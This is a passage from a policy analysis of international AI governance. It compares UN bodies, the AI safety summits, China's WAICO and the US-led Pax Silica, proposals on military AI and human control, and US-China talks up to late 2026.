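The best argument for China's sincerity starts in the late 2010s, when, according to Singer and colleagues, some Chinese scientists were already worried about advanced AI, well before the subject was useful to Chinese diplomats. Some of these scientists now advise the leadership, and Singer and colleagues think that a speech by Xi may show their influence. Much of China's work on AI safety is also meant for Chinese readers. The national standards committee for cybersecurity has set up a working group on AI safety, CAICT has added frontier risks to its tests, and Concordia AI reported in September 2026 that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the combination of AI with biology. If the government only wanted to impress foreigners, it would probably not put this much effort into technical standards in Chinese.

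The opposing case is that Beijing has been careful to pursue safety only where it requires no sacrifice. The association debuted at a summit in Paris, and its backers described it in English as China's version of an AI safety institute, but it had no power over Chinese companies. The think tank that tested coding models ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it considered the risk unlikely in the near term. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* notes that official guidelines for AI emergencies mention frontier risks only briefly. Chinese companies also keep publishing the weights of increasingly capable models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) calls this a deliberate state strategy to make the world dependent on Chinese AI, although its report argues for American countermeasures and is not a neutral source on Chinese motives.

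The Chinese experts are most likely sincere, and China's leaders probably agree with them up to the point where safety would slow growth. The lack of binding tests for frontier models shows that the danger has been a low priority, but it doesn't show that the concern is fake. By that standard, Washington's concern would be fake too, since it spent more than a year without any procedure for frontier models and then adopted a secret one.

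Decisions that required China to give something up would be better evidence of its sincerity than more speeches. Strong evidence would include regulators delaying a valuable model because it had failed a test on biological weapons, or setting a pass mark for such dangers that also covered models still inside laboratories. Publishing bad results or letting foreign testers repeat the tests would help too. If models with much greater abilities kept passing through a process that mainly checks their politics, the diplomatic explanation would become very hard to reject. A possible early case is GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in stages in September 2026. The delay would be strong evidence of Beijing's sincerity if officials asked for it on safety grounds, but no evidence either way if Z.ai was only managing its launch.

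## Who should set international AI rules: the UN, allied groups or a new organisation

No international body has the power to tell the United States or China when an AI model is too dangerous to release, and the two governments disagree about which body should try. American officials prefer groups whose members they can choose. Chinese officials want the United Nations to be the "main channel" for AI governance, China Daily has reported, but they have also founded their own organisation in Shanghai.

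The choice of body affects what the rules cover. If all 193 UN members have an equal vote, access to technology will tend to come first, because most of them lack it. A group of rich allies will probably spend more time on security and supply chains.

### The case for each

The UN's advantage is that it includes every country. Its secretary-general, António Guterres, said in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). A rule that most of the world helped to write would be harder to dismiss as a way to protect American or Chinese companies. But General Assembly resolutions are not binding, and a majority of small states cannot force the two leading AI powers to comply. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the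 University of the Aegean, complains that little of substance has happened at the UN and that nobody there is discussing a treaty to regulate AI.

Allied groups can move faster than the UN. At Bletchley, eleven parties took a single afternoon to agree to work together on testing frontier models, and governments that already share intelligence can share test results that they would not show to 193 delegations. But an allied group leaves out China, which builds some of the world's most capable models and lets anyone download many of them. The allies can test a Chinese model after its release, but they have no say in its development. They also depend on Washington. Since the US government held back Claude Fable 5, many members of Pax Silica, an American-led technology group, have wanted reassurance that they will keep their access to American frontier models, according to the discussion that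 Tanner and colleagues summarise.

A new organisation could give developing countries more attention than the G7 does and start work sooner than the UN. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) quotes an Asian diplomat who told Reuters that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries". The main objection is that China would have the most influence over the new organisation. Without Western members, it also could not set rules for American companies, just as the allied groups cannot set rules for Chinese ones.

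### The UN resolutions of 2024

At the UN, China and the United States began by supporting each other's proposals on AI. On 21 March 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 78/265, an American proposal on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. More than 120 countries co-sponsored it, including China. On 1 July the Assembly adopted resolution 78/311, a Chinese proposal to give developing countries more help in building their own AI capacity. It had more than 140 co-sponsors, including the United States. The Assembly adopted both without a vote, and the White House later cited the two countries' "co-sponsorship of each other's resolutions" as a sign of progress.

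The American resolution focused on safeguards and human rights, while the Chinese one focused on training, infrastructure and a "non-discriminatory business environment", a phrase that Beijing could quote against the chip controls. Each government could accept the other's text because both resolutions covered only civilian AI and neither required it to change a policy. The sponsorship therefore shows that the two governments could agree on aims, but it is poor evidence that they would have agreed on rules.

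### The scientific panel and the Geneva dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up two bodies through resolution 79/325. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence, and governments discuss it at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. When the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, the United States forced a vote, arguing that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate, and lost by 117 to 2. Paraguay cast the other vote against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and China and most American allies voted in favour.

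Yoshua Bengio chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Their first report, in July 2026, covered seven subjects, from economics to child safety. The panel found that the length of the software tasks AI agents can handle is doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lag behind. It also warned that any regulator that waits for clear evidence of a danger may be too late to act.

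Governments, companies, academics and campaigners attended the first session of the Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The American delegation argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while the Chinese delegation presented its country's cheap open-source models as a public good that could narrow global inequality, according to TNW. Roberto Viola, representing the European Union, wanted policy to have a credible and independent scientific basis.

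Tanner and colleagues report that participants at a forum disagreed about the session. More than one called it the first real chance for governments in the Global South to shape AI governance, while others found the debate abstract. The Dialogue's future is uncertain because the Assembly has authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027, whereas the panel has a three-year mandate.

The more practical work in Geneva that week took place at a conference of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency. There CAICT, the Chinese industry ministry's think tank, launched an initiative for organisations around the world to pool their methods and resources for testing AI models. This is closer to what frontier safety requires than most of the speeches were. Its value will depend on whether CAICT shares its tests for dangerous capabilities and whether American testers,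 who have reason to keep their own tests secret, want to take part.

### The summits after Bletchley

The British summit led to others in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. None of their texts is binding, but the lists of signatories show which descriptions of AI each government was willing to support.

| Summit | Text | China | United States | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders' Seoul Declaration | Not a party, and absent from the leaders' session | Signed | The US wanted closer cooperation among like-minded countries on safety |
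| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministers' statement on safety, innovation and inclusivity | Attended but did not sign | Signed | China gave no detailed public explanation |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | Signed | Declined | Vance warned against excessive regulation. China supported wider access |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Declaration on AI Impact | Signed | Signed | Neither explained its signature at length. The text was voluntary and mostly about the benefits of AI |

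The same eleven parties that had joined the testing arrangement at Bletchley signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul. The hosts had thus made the like-minded session the main event and moved China to the ministers' meeting the next day. The ministers' statement was the most demanding of the four texts on safety. In it, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on thresholds at which a frontier model would pose severe risks, and gave examples such as help with chemical or biological weapons. China did not sign, which is the best evidence in the table that it was reluctant to go further than Bletchley. This evidence is not conclusive, because a government may also decline to sign a text that a smaller group has largely shaped without it.

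The positions reversed in Paris, where the French hosts made access, sustainability and work the main themes, which suited China and alienated the new American administration. Britain also declined to sign, saying that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. This was nearly the opposite of the objection from Vance, who wanted fewer rules. The allies split three ways over a document with no legal force, although they are supposed to be able to agree quickly.

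In New Delhi, 86 countries and two international organisations initially endorsed the declaration, which called for AI to be "secure, trustworthy and robust". The United States signed it the same week that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected global governance of AI at the summit. Signing was consistent with his position because the declaration created no such governance. The United States and China had agreed again, but on much less than at Bletchley, where they accepted that frontier AI could do catastrophic harm.

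### WAICO, from proposal to agreement

While the summits moved away from safety, China was preparing a permanent organisation, which Premier Li Qiang proposed on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Ma Zhaoxu, a vice-minister of foreign affairs, said that it would first draft technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. In November, Xi promoted the idea at a meeting of Asian and Pacific leaders in South Korea that the United States skipped.

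Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and Guterres attended, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). He called WAICO a "natural development" of the Initiative. That overstates the continuity, because in 2023 China had asked for talks on an institution within the UN framework, whereas WAICO is independent of the UN.

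The founders included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Kenya. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. By November the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, according to the financial news outlet Yicai (2026).

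Participants in the July discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise dismissed WAICO as mostly an "optics exercise" with few African members. The claim about African members was unfair even then, because ten of the original 29 signatories were African. SESEC, a project that follows Chinese technical standards for European standards bodies, lists 37 members in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*: 16 in Asia (including Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. It cites a Chinese estimate that these countries cover nearly half of the world's land and people, though China accounts for a large part of both.

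The critics were right that no major Western country had joined. India, the world's most populous country, hasn't joined either. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, about 80 countries and international organisations sent senior representatives to the governance meeting in Shanghai that week, which means many governments were willing to attend without signing.

#### What the agreement says about safety

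According to Magliveras, Article 2 of the agreement gives WAICO four purposes: to develop human-centred AI that is available to all, to expand international cooperation in a "non-discriminatory" environment, to narrow the gap in access, and to address AI's risks together while promoting "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy" AI. Article 3 restricts the organisation to civilian AI and lists its functions: matching countries that need AI with suppliers, building capacity, coordinating national strategies, rules and technical standards, supporting open-source development, promoting global governance in line with the UN's work, and cooperating with other organisations.

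Safety is one of WAICO's four purposes but does not appear by name among its functions. Members could write safety standards when they coordinate their rules, and the Council, WAICO's decision-making body, could use its power to create working groups to set one up for testing models or collecting incident reports. But none of the functions Magliveras describes obliges a member to test a model, report an accident or let anyone inspect a laboratory. The priorities also seem to have shifted since Ma promised guidelines. In November 2026, the foreign ministry's spokesman described the next steps in terms of practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South, according to Yicai.

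Supporters could reasonably argue that most members must train engineers before they can test AI models. That argument does not apply to China, the only member whose companies are close to the frontier of AI development. China could have accepted testing duties in the agreement while other members trained their engineers.

#### How it would decide, and what is still open

WAICO's decision rules are more equal than those of the UN Security Council, where five countries have vetoes. Its Council tries to reach a consensus. If it fails, a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting can decide, provided at least two-thirds of all members attend. With 38 members, at least 26 would have to attend, and if only those 26 voted, 18 could approve a decision. China would have one vote, but it will surely have more influence than that suggests, because it would also be the host, probably one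 of the largest contributors and the main supplier of the technology.

The WAICO agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November 2026 (Beijing Daily, 2026), making China the first country to do so. If two others followed and the rest delayed, the organisation would start with three members and a quorum of two. Magliveras points out that a single vote might then be enough for a decision if the other member present abstained. He thinks the low threshold guarantees an early start but leaves WAICO's future uncertain if more countries do not ratify.

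Much of the rest is undecided. WAICO was still settling its leadership when SESEC described it, and the agreement does not define the chairperson's powers. Members will pay contributions based on the classes used by the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, but the Council has to set the scale. Companies and individuals may also give money if the Council approves and the gift does not distort WAICO's purposes. This could become a problem because WAICO matches buyers with suppliers, and a company that sells AI to its members might also be paying for its staff.

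WAICO's relationship with the UN may be the most important open question. Magliveras suggests that if WAICO wrote binding principles, the UN could hardly leave it out of its own discussions, so China could use WAICO to influence the UN. But China has not proposed binding principles, and WAICO's members would first have to agree on them. Economic Daily (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, justifies the organisation by the severe fragmentation of AI governance and the weak representation of developing countries. Weak representation is a good argument for WAICO, but fragmentation is a weaker one, since a new organisation adds to it unless it replaces some of the existing ones.

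### Pax Silica

The nearest American counterpart, Pax Silica, has a different purpose. The State Department launched it in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration on securing the supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths, the metals that much advanced electronics depends on. Ten partners joined at its second summit, in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026: the EU, Germany, Greece, the Netherlands, Kazakhstan, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama. That brought the total to 24, according to Tanner and colleagues.

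| | WAICO | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|
| Led by | China | United States |
| Begun | Agreement signed July 2026 | Declaration launched December 2025 |
| Size | 38 founding members | 24 signatories |
| Legal form | Treaty, not yet in force when China ratified it | Non-binding declaration |
| Main business | Access to AI, training, shared standards | Supply chains for chips, AI and minerals |
| On AI safety | One of four purposes, with no testing duties | Outside its main business |

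Kazakhstan appears to be the only country in both groups. It joined Pax Silica in late June and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. Its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised China's leadership at the Shanghai conference. SESEC's list of WAICO members includes none of the other partners that joined Pax Silica in June. It also omits Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea, which signed at Pax Silica's launch, and India, which joined in February.

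Kazakhstan's case shows that a country can belong to both groups, at least for now. Brazil and Kenya signed the WAICO agreement a month after joining the discussions at the G7 summit in France as partner countries. For a middle-sized country, minerals and investment from one side and training from the other may look like a sensible combination. Still, several of the experts quoted by Tanner and colleagues worried that the two groups together would encourage the view that two blocs are forming. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* cites a Chinese research institute that already describes "two divergent paths", with WAICO's openness on one side and America's "exclusive" groups on the other.

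It is also unclear what Pax Silica offers. Experts at the same discussion noted that it had no public roadmap and little money for its ambitions. In July the State Department invited bids for three projects worth between $1 million and $50 million each. They centre on a system to certify and track shipments of chips, AI equipment and critical minerals, which officials will first test with Panama's ports and customs. This system could become an international standard, and members would have a commercial reason to follow it. However, it would only govern where chips go, not how people use them afterwards.

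### What governments asked for

In the consultations before the Geneva dialogue, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups chose safety. This helps to explain China's appeal. Beijing has put development at the centre of its diplomacy since 2023, whereas the Bletchley and Seoul summits dealt mainly with dangers from models that most countries will never build.

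A government can rank safety second and still care about it, and it can want AI capacity without wanting it from China. More than 140 countries co-sponsored China's resolution on capacity-building, but only 38 had joined WAICO by November 2026, and the United States found 34 partners for its own statement on AI opportunities in June. Sponsoring a resolution is free, whereas joining an organisation involves fees and may oblige a government to explain itself to Washington.

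In a body where only governments vote, a proposal for international safety rules will probably fail if it offers poorer countries nothing but restrictions, even if the science behind it is strong. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty addressed a similar problem by promising access to peaceful nuclear technology to countries that gave up nuclear weapons. An AI agreement might offer computing power and training to governments that accepted safety tests for the systems they used. WAICO is well placed to make such an offer because it will match countries with suppliers, but its members have not attached safety conditions to that work. The United States has more computing power to offer but has so far shown little interest in using it this way.

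### Small agreements first

The Security Council discussed AI on 23 September 2026, the day after Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected global control of it. According to Roytburg, Pakistan's foreign minister said the priority was to "retain human judgment and control", but also warned against safety measures that deny countries technology. The Council is the only UN body that can impose duties on every member state. But the United States and China each have a veto, so it can act on AI only if both allow it.

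Dario Amodei proposed to the Council a plan that moves from narrow bans to verification and then a global alert system, which is one way to proceed despite the lack of agreement. The *AIxGeo Moving Beyond Competition Report* (2026), a Cambridge policy paper based on 714 documents from the UN, NATO and two economic organisations, similarly argues that cooperation in specific fields can make progress without comprehensive agreement on principles.

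Amodei's three steps do not all need the same forum. His example of a first step, a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, suits the UN, where nearly every country could join. The ban would add little to the law, because the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already bans these weapons regardless of how their makers design them. But the convention has no inspectors, and a new ban without them would be just as hard to enforce.

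A universal forum would help least with verification, because inspectors would need access to American and Chinese laboratories. Votes from the other 191 countries could increase the pressure on the two governments but could not force them to grant access. Allied governments can practise by testing each other's models, as the British and American institutes do, which would at least show which methods work before anyone proposed them to Beijing.

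The alert system has a good precedent. Within five months of the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, governments agreed on a convention that requires countries to notify the International Atomic Energy Agency of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. The Soviet Union and the United States both joined during the Cold War. A similar arrangement for AI would need an agreed definition of an incident and an office to receive the reports, which a UN agency could provide. It would be of limited use without China and the United States, because the most serious incidents are likely to begin there.

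## Limits on military AI

Most of the international texts on AI, including the Bletchley Declaration and the WAICO agreement, leave out its military uses, but the Initiative has one sentence on them. In the version from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, it states that all countries, "especially major countries", should take a "prudent and responsible attitude" to developing and using AI in the military field.

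Chinese and American officials have discussed military AI in UN papers, at a series of summits, and in two understandings between their presidents. Both governments want people to remain responsible for the use of force, but have said very little about what the responsible person has to do.

### China's proposals at the United Nations

China set out its position on military AI in December 2021 at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The *Position Paper of the People’s Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2021) asked countries, especially major ones, not to seek "absolute military advantage" through AI. It also called on every country to keep its weapons under human control, with people able to suspend them at any time.

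Eight months later, the Chinese government said which weapons it would ban. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) gives "unacceptable" autonomous weapons five characteristics:

- They carry enough explosive, or other means, to kill.
- They carry out the whole task without human intervention or control.
- Nobody can stop them once they have started.
- They kill and maim regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
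- They learn by themselves and expand their abilities beyond what people expected.

China proposed a legal ban on weapons with all five characteristics, modelled on the CCW's protocol against blinding lasers. It would leave other autonomous weapons to national regulation, provided they stay under human control and comply with the laws of war. China argues that autonomy does not always make a weapon indiscriminate. A reconnaissance drone, for example, may fly itself without choosing whom to kill. A general ban could also weaken a country's legitimate defences.

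This is a reasonable argument for a narrow ban, which more governments might accept. But the five conditions are so narrow that the ban would cover almost nothing an army wants. Few commanders would want a weapon that they could not stop and that might attack their own troops. A weapon with a working off switch would not meet the third condition, even if it chose its own targets. The laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks.

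The Chinese position has changed little since then. *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, again calls for human control and restraint by major countries. It also proposes testing military AI according to its level of risk, as the Initiative does for AI in general, but leaves each country to write its own rules. China's *Working paper* (2025) calls the CCW the "most appropriate forum" for discussing autonomous weapons.

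### The American Political Declaration

The United States promoted good practice instead of a ban. On 16 February 2023 it presented the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding text with ten measures. Steene and Jenks (2023) explain each measure in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser, had helped develop the declaration.

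Under the measures, senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of high-consequence systems. Engineers should test each system for a well-defined use and include safeguards, such as a way to deactivate it if it behaves unexpectedly. Its users should have enough training to resist "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine's recommendations too much.

The measures have the advantage of covering software that analyses intelligence or recommends decisions as well as weapons, and an army can start using them without waiting for diplomats to define an autonomous weapon. However, the measures forbid no weapon and do not mention nuclear arms.

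On the first day of the Bletchley summit, Kamala Harris announced that 32 states had endorsed the Political Declaration. The number rose to 47 later that month (Vergun, *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, 2023) and to 54 by March 2024 (Akin Gump, *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI*, 2024). The U.S. State Department's list (2023) includes Britain, Japan, Germany and South Korea, as well as Libya, Malawi and Morocco. The South China Morning Post described China as "notably absent".

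China's reasons for not endorsing the American framework can only be inferred. Little in the measures contradicts China's own papers, and the ability to deactivate a weapon is close to what China asked for in 2021. China probably objected more to the sponsor and the forum. When the United States presented its framework, China recommended working through the UN, according to the South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*. Endorsing states also promise to promote the measures to other countries, so Chinese diplomats would have had to promote an American text.

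### The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña

The Netherlands, South Korea and Spain have each hosted a summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). All three summits produced non-binding texts.

| | The Hague, February 2023 | Seoul, September 2024 | A Coruña, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Call to Action | Blueprint for Action | Pathways to Action |
| Role of people | Remain responsible and accountable for decisions | "Appropriate human involvement", including control over the use of force | AI should support human judgement, not replace it |
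| Nuclear weapons | Not mentioned | Human control over actions critical to their use | Not mentioned |
| Supporting states | About 60 | 61 | 35 on the day, later 45 |
| China | Signed | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| United States | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |

The Hague text was the easiest to sign. In it, REAIM (2023) participants acknowledged that armies risked making mistakes by adopting AI too early and falling behind by adopting it too late. They invited states to write national strategies and called for human oversight, "bearing in mind human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities". The Government of the Netherlands (2023) also announced a global commission to study the subject. Courthouse News and Reuters reported that China and the United States had signed the text.

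The Seoul Blueprint, *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (REAIM, 2024), lists the military uses of AI that governments thought deserved most attention, including AI-enabled weapons, cyber operations and systems that support combat decisions. It also calls for human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. RSIS (2025), a Singapore research institute, considered it a step up from the Hague text. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs counts 61 supporting states but does not name them (*Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024*, 2024). Reuters reported that the United States supported the Blueprint and China did not (Joyce Lee, *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out*).

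China may have refused because of the nuclear clause. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* recalled that the White House had already complained that China was unwilling to make a commitment in this area. China may also have objected to a passage on preventing "irresponsible actors" from acquiring harmful military AI. The drafters added that such measures should not restrict civilian access, but Chinese officials may still have read the passage as support for the American chip controls.

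The text from A Coruña is the most practical of the three. REAIM (2026) participants recommended legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons, records that let investigators trace decisions, and procedures for reporting incidents. The amount of human involvement should depend on the situation and on factors such as the operator's training and fatigue. Governments could also exchange policies, hold joint exercises, arrange visits and set up crisis communications.

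Only 35 of the 85 countries at the summit signed on the day, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later listed 45, including the nuclear powers Britain, France and Pakistan, but neither China nor the United States. (The Dawn article implies that China had stayed out of the Hague text as well, which contradicts the reports from 2023.)

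Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitate. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said that others were uncomfortable with more concrete policies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the situation a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each government might accept restrictions but fears that its rivals will not. The description fits China and the United States well, although neither is known to have given this fear as its reason for staying out.

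Members of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide whether to start negotiating rules on autonomous weapons. The CCW works by consensus, and Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", so the members agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (JURIST, 2026) also attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition. The conference ended two days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, where, by the American account, they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions.

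### Lima and Shenzhen

Joe Biden and Xi reached the first of the two presidential understandings in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. They affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House readout and China's published account of the meeting both include this point. The two presidents also agreed to develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner", a phrase from China's 2021 paper.

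The Lima understanding between Biden and Xi is narrower than the Seoul clause that China had declined to sign two months earlier. The Seoul clause called for human control over actions that inform a nuclear decision as well as those that carry it out. If an AI warning system wrongly reported incoming missiles and a president with ten minutes to respond ordered a launch, the order would be consistent with the Lima understanding because a human made the decision, even though it was based on the system's error.

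The Lima understanding is fairly clear within its limits, because the decision to use a nuclear weapon is a single, recognisable event and very few people have the authority to make it. Those people do not want to hand the decision to a machine, so the understanding requires little of them and is likely to last.

The second understanding is known mainly from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. On 20 November 2026, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, he described it in an interview with CNBC, which AsiaOne carried in a Reuters report. He gave three versions, using the administration's term "SI" for AI:

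- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

The first version covers every military decision, including where to send a supply lorry. The second covers only major actions, and the third covers only the start of a major operation. Under the third version, a general could order an attack in the morning and let drones choose targets until the evening. The first version also has a human "involved" in a decision the AI makes, which is weaker than a human making the decision with the AI's help.

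| | Lima, 2024 | Shenzhen, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Presidents | Biden and Xi | Trump and Xi |
| Decisions covered | Use of nuclear weapons | "Any" military decisions, or only "major" ones |
| What people must have | Control | Involvement |
| American record | White House readout | Bessent's interview |
| Chinese record | Official account of the meeting | General statement on human control of AI, with no military promise |

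Voice of America reported that the Shenzhen agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. China's account said only that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", a phrase that covers chatbots as well as weapons. Bessent may well have described the conversation accurately, and Xi could have agreed to the principle without contradicting any of China's papers. But if a dispute arose over a drone attack, the two governments would have no agreed text to consult, and Chinese officials or a later American administration could say that the agreement had been something different.

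### An officer with 30 seconds

Suppose that, during a war at sea, an AI system combines satellite images, radar and radio signals to find targets on the enemy's coast. It recommends 120 targets an hour to one officer, who has 30 seconds to approve or reject each. For each one, his screen shows a picture, the label "missile launcher" and a confidence score of 92%. He approves them all. If the scores are accurate, nearly ten targets an hour are not missile launchers, and some of those may be fuel lorries or buses.

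A human was involved in every decision, so the system would satisfy all three of Bessent's versions. It would also fall outside China's category of unacceptable weapons, because the officer intervenes and can stop the attack. The American Political Declaration is more useful here because it would require training against automation bias and rigorous testing before use, although a well-trained officer would still have only 30 seconds.

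The REAIM texts come closest to addressing the problem of how little time people may have to review an AI system's output. Participants in The Hague mentioned limits on human time, and those in A Coruña wanted AI to support judgement instead of replacing it. An officer who is short of time is probably not exercising much judgement, but no government set a minimum. No single minimum would suit every weapon, since thirty seconds may be plenty to confirm a warship in open water but far too little to identify a lorry in a town.

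The term "human involvement" leaves more than time undefined. The officer may be unable to see the evidence behind the score. His superiors may expect him to approve nearly everything, and may ask for an explanation only when he refuses. It is also unclear which decision matters most. He approved the individual targets, but someone else decided the system was good enough to use, and a third person set the pace of 120 targets an hour.

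A strict rule that a person must approve every shot could also get a ship's crew killed, because its defences may have only a few seconds to shoot down an incoming missile. Neither the Chinese nor the US navy is likely to accept that risk, so "any military decisions" is almost certainly not meant literally.

### Why the promise is hard to check

Arms inspectors can count missile silos because silos are large and hard to move. Human approval is harder to verify because it may be only a software setting. An inspector could watch an officer press "approve", and an update could remove that step the next day without visibly changing the weapon. The temptation to remove it would be greatest in a war, when jamming cuts the link between a drone and its operator and the side that waits for approval may lose.

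Inspections would also reveal secrets. If Chinese engineers learned how an American system recognises a missile launcher, they could disguise their launchers to fool it, and American engineers could do the same to Chinese systems. The Political Declaration therefore calls for military AI that a country's own defence personnel can audit. Steene and Jenks point out that the measure is not meant to give outsiders the same access.

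National rules can also change. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to review most such systems before development and again before use. On 5 June 2026, Trump ordered an update of that directive within 90 days, according to Tanner and colleagues. The same memorandum tells officials to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. A supplier that insisted on keeping the officer's approval step could therefore lose its contracts. These measures don't break the Shenzhen understanding, which depends heavily on rules that each government writes for itself.

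A promise that cannot be verified has some value, because an officer who objects to removing human approval can cite it and a public reversal becomes more embarrassing. But a rival needs much more than that before it gives up a military advantage.

### Definitions and exchanges that would help

The easiest improvement would be for both governments to publish the same wording of the Shenzhen understanding. They would then have to decide whether it covers individual attacks or only the start of an operation, and define "major". One workable definition would be any attack on another country's territory, ships, aircraft or satellites, except defence against incoming missiles. They could also specify that the person involved must see the main evidence, have enough time to assess it and be free to refuse.

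The two governments could discuss these definitions without revealing any code. In a joint exercise, American and Chinese officers could work through the 30-second approval and say whether their own rules would allow it. If their answers differed, both sides would learn that they interpret "involved" differently. The exchanges of policies and crisis communications proposed in A Coruña would also suit the two rivals, even though neither signed the text. A direct line would be particularly useful if one side's autonomous vessel fired by mistake and that side needed to explain the error before the other fired back.

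Logs could provide some evidence after an attack. A military could record who approved it, what that person saw and how long the decision took. It could give the other government a digital fingerprint of the log, a short code that reveals nothing about the contents but no longer matches if anyone alters the log. If the attack were disputed, investigators could use the code to check whether anyone had changed the log since the attack, but they would still have to trust that the military had made the original log honestly.

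## What direct talks between Washington and Beijing have produced

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. It resembles the crisis communications for military AI that other governments had recommended at A Coruña, but it covers AI in general. Neither country has published rules for using the channel. They also established a regular dialogue. The channel and the dialogue are the main results of three years of direct talks.

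| Meeting | Who led | Result on AI | In writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woodside, California, 15 November 2023 | Biden and Xi | Agreement to hold government talks | Separate readouts |
| Geneva, 14 May 2024 | Officials from the White House and the two foreign ministries | Exchange of views | Separate readouts |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Trump and Xi | None listed by the White House | American fact sheet that omits AI |
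| New York, 19–20 September 2026 | Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng | American proposal for incident alerts | Separate public accounts |
| Washington, 24 September 2026 | Trump and Xi | Regular dialogue and incident channel | Separate lists of outcomes, almost identical on AI |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi | General support for human control | Chinese readout; American account in interviews |

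The public record contains no joint text on AI from any of these meetings. Each government describes them in its own words, so a point in both accounts is much better evidence of agreement than a point in only one.

### Woodside and Geneva

Biden and Xi met at Woodside two weeks after the Bletchley summit. According to the American readout, they affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI and improve its safety through government talks. Chinese officials also reported an agreement to set up government talks on AI, but did not give their purpose.

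The first session took six months to arrange. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department, both technology specialists, led the American delegation to Geneva. The Chinese delegation included officials from the science ministry and the CAC, but its leader, Yang Tao, ran the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania. Beijing seems to have regarded the session as part of its relations with Washington as much as a technical discussion.

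In its readout, the United States called the talks candid and constructive and said its delegation had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. Chinese officials also called the talks constructive. They said they had taken a stern position on American restrictions and pressure in AI, and they repeated their support for the United Nations as the main channel for governance. Neither government's account mentioned the other's complaint.

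### Two years without a session

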